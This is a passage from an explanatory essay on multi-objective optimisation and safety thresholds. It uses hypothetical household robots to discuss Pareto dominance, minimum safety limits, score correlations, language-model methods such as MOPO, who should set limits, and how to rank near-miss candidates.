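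J is a dominance-resistant solution. To dominate it, a robot would have to score at least 9 on all 11 other objectives. If scores are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 10, the chance that a random robot does so is one in 100 billion. A search can therefore keep J indefinitely, and NSGA-II may even favour it as a parent, as with the clumsy robot.

For safety, it matters little whether J is a search failure or a true point on the front. If no achievable robot matches J on the other 11 objectives and also stops more reliably, J is Pareto optimal and a perfect search would return it, but that does not make it acceptable. Rejecting J requires a judgement about how bad a stopping score of 0 is.

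### Minimum thresholds

The manufacturer can express that judgement directly by setting a threshold for each of the nine safety objectives. It rejects any robot that falls below one and compares the rest on chores, speed and running cost. If scores are independent, dominance can rank one in four pairs of passing robots (1/2²) on those three objectives, compared with one in 2,048 (1/2¹¹) on all 12. Among 100 passing robots, about 14 would be non-dominated on the three objectives, compared with about 98 on all 12.

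Thresholds also reduce the computation. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's method has to test a list of targets at every corner of its grid, while a designer with one list of thresholds has to test only that list. Even a single test can be hard, however.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies thresholds to language models. Its method, MOPO, maximises one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable minimums, and can handle models with billions of parameters. Agnihotri warns that the usual alternative, adding a penalty for each violation, often enforces limits weakly or makes training oscillate.

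The gain in comparability depends on how the scores are correlated. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness scores for responses from a model trained for neither. Only 26% of response pairs had the same order on both scores, compared with 50% for independent scores, so dominance would rank about as few pairs as it would with three independent objectives.

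They did not measure how different safety scores correlate, which matters more with nine safety objectives. If every pair of the 12 objectives had a correlation of 1/2, as in the shared-competence model described earlier, dominance would rank 15% of pairs of candidates before any thresholds and 50% of pairs in which both candidates pass them. The thresholds would then add much less selection pressure, but they would still reject J. A developer can estimate these correlations by applying all nine scorers to the same responses, though an average correlation can miss a rare conflict.

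The thresholds improve the ranking, but random robots may rarely pass all of them. If half pass each threshold independently, only one in 512 passes all nine, so a starting population of 100 would probably contain none. A common solution is to rank failing robots by how far they fall short, which guides the search towards the thresholds.

The search does not reward safety beyond the threshold. If safer robots are slower, it will tend to return robots that barely pass, and measurement errors will let through some that should have failed. To allow for this, the manufacturer can set stricter thresholds during training than for sale, and test the chosen robot in new trials. It can also keep recording the exact safety scores and use them to choose between otherwise similar robots.

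### Who sets the thresholds

Vamplew and colleagues point out that the engineers who build a system are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for how others use it. This matters for setting thresholds as much as for setting weights. An owner can reasonably decide how many broken vases to tolerate, but guests, children and neighbours did not agree to the owner's choices. Limits on collisions, fire and leaks of their private information should therefore come from a regulator or another body that represents them.

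Thresholds are often easier to discuss than weights because people can state them in ordinary units, such as one ignored stop command in 10,000. They still imply a trade-off, which changes abruptly at the limit. When a robot just fails the limit, no gain elsewhere can compensate for a further loss, but when it just meets the limit, any gain can. A robot that slightly exceeds the limit on water damage ranks below one that barely meets every limit. Thresholds therefore suit harms that people would refuse to trade, while other harms are better treated as ordinary objectives.

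How a limit is defined also matters. Agnihotri uses a standard definition that limits the long-run average, so a limit of two broken vases a year would allow 20 in one year and none in the next nine. That may be tolerable for vases, but for fires the limit should apply to the chance that one happens at all.

### When no policy passes

Failing to find a passing robot doesn't prove that none exists, so the manufacturer should first try more computation or another method. If that fails, choosing how to rank near misses becomes a safety decision. Suppose every safety threshold is 5. Robot L scores 4 on all nine safety objectives, while robot M meets eight of the thresholds but scores 0 on stopping when told. L's shortfalls add up to 9 and M's to 5, so minimising the total ranks M first, even though it never stops when told. Minimising the largest shortfall puts L first.

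It is better to agree in advance which thresholds may be relaxed, in what order and by whom. Otherwise the people who most want to sell the robot will choose which threshold to relax after seeing which one blocks the sale. Another option is to restrict the robot's use, for example to rooms without children, and test it again under those conditions.

A household robot can meet all nine safety thresholds by never moving. A conflict appears only when the manufacturer also requires a minimum level of usefulness, and if no robot meets both requirements, the manufacturer can decline to sell one. Some systems cannot safely do nothing. In Vamplew and colleagues' factory example, a parrot may fly into the production line before anyone can safely shut the line down. The control system must then act at once, and people can only review its choice afterwards.
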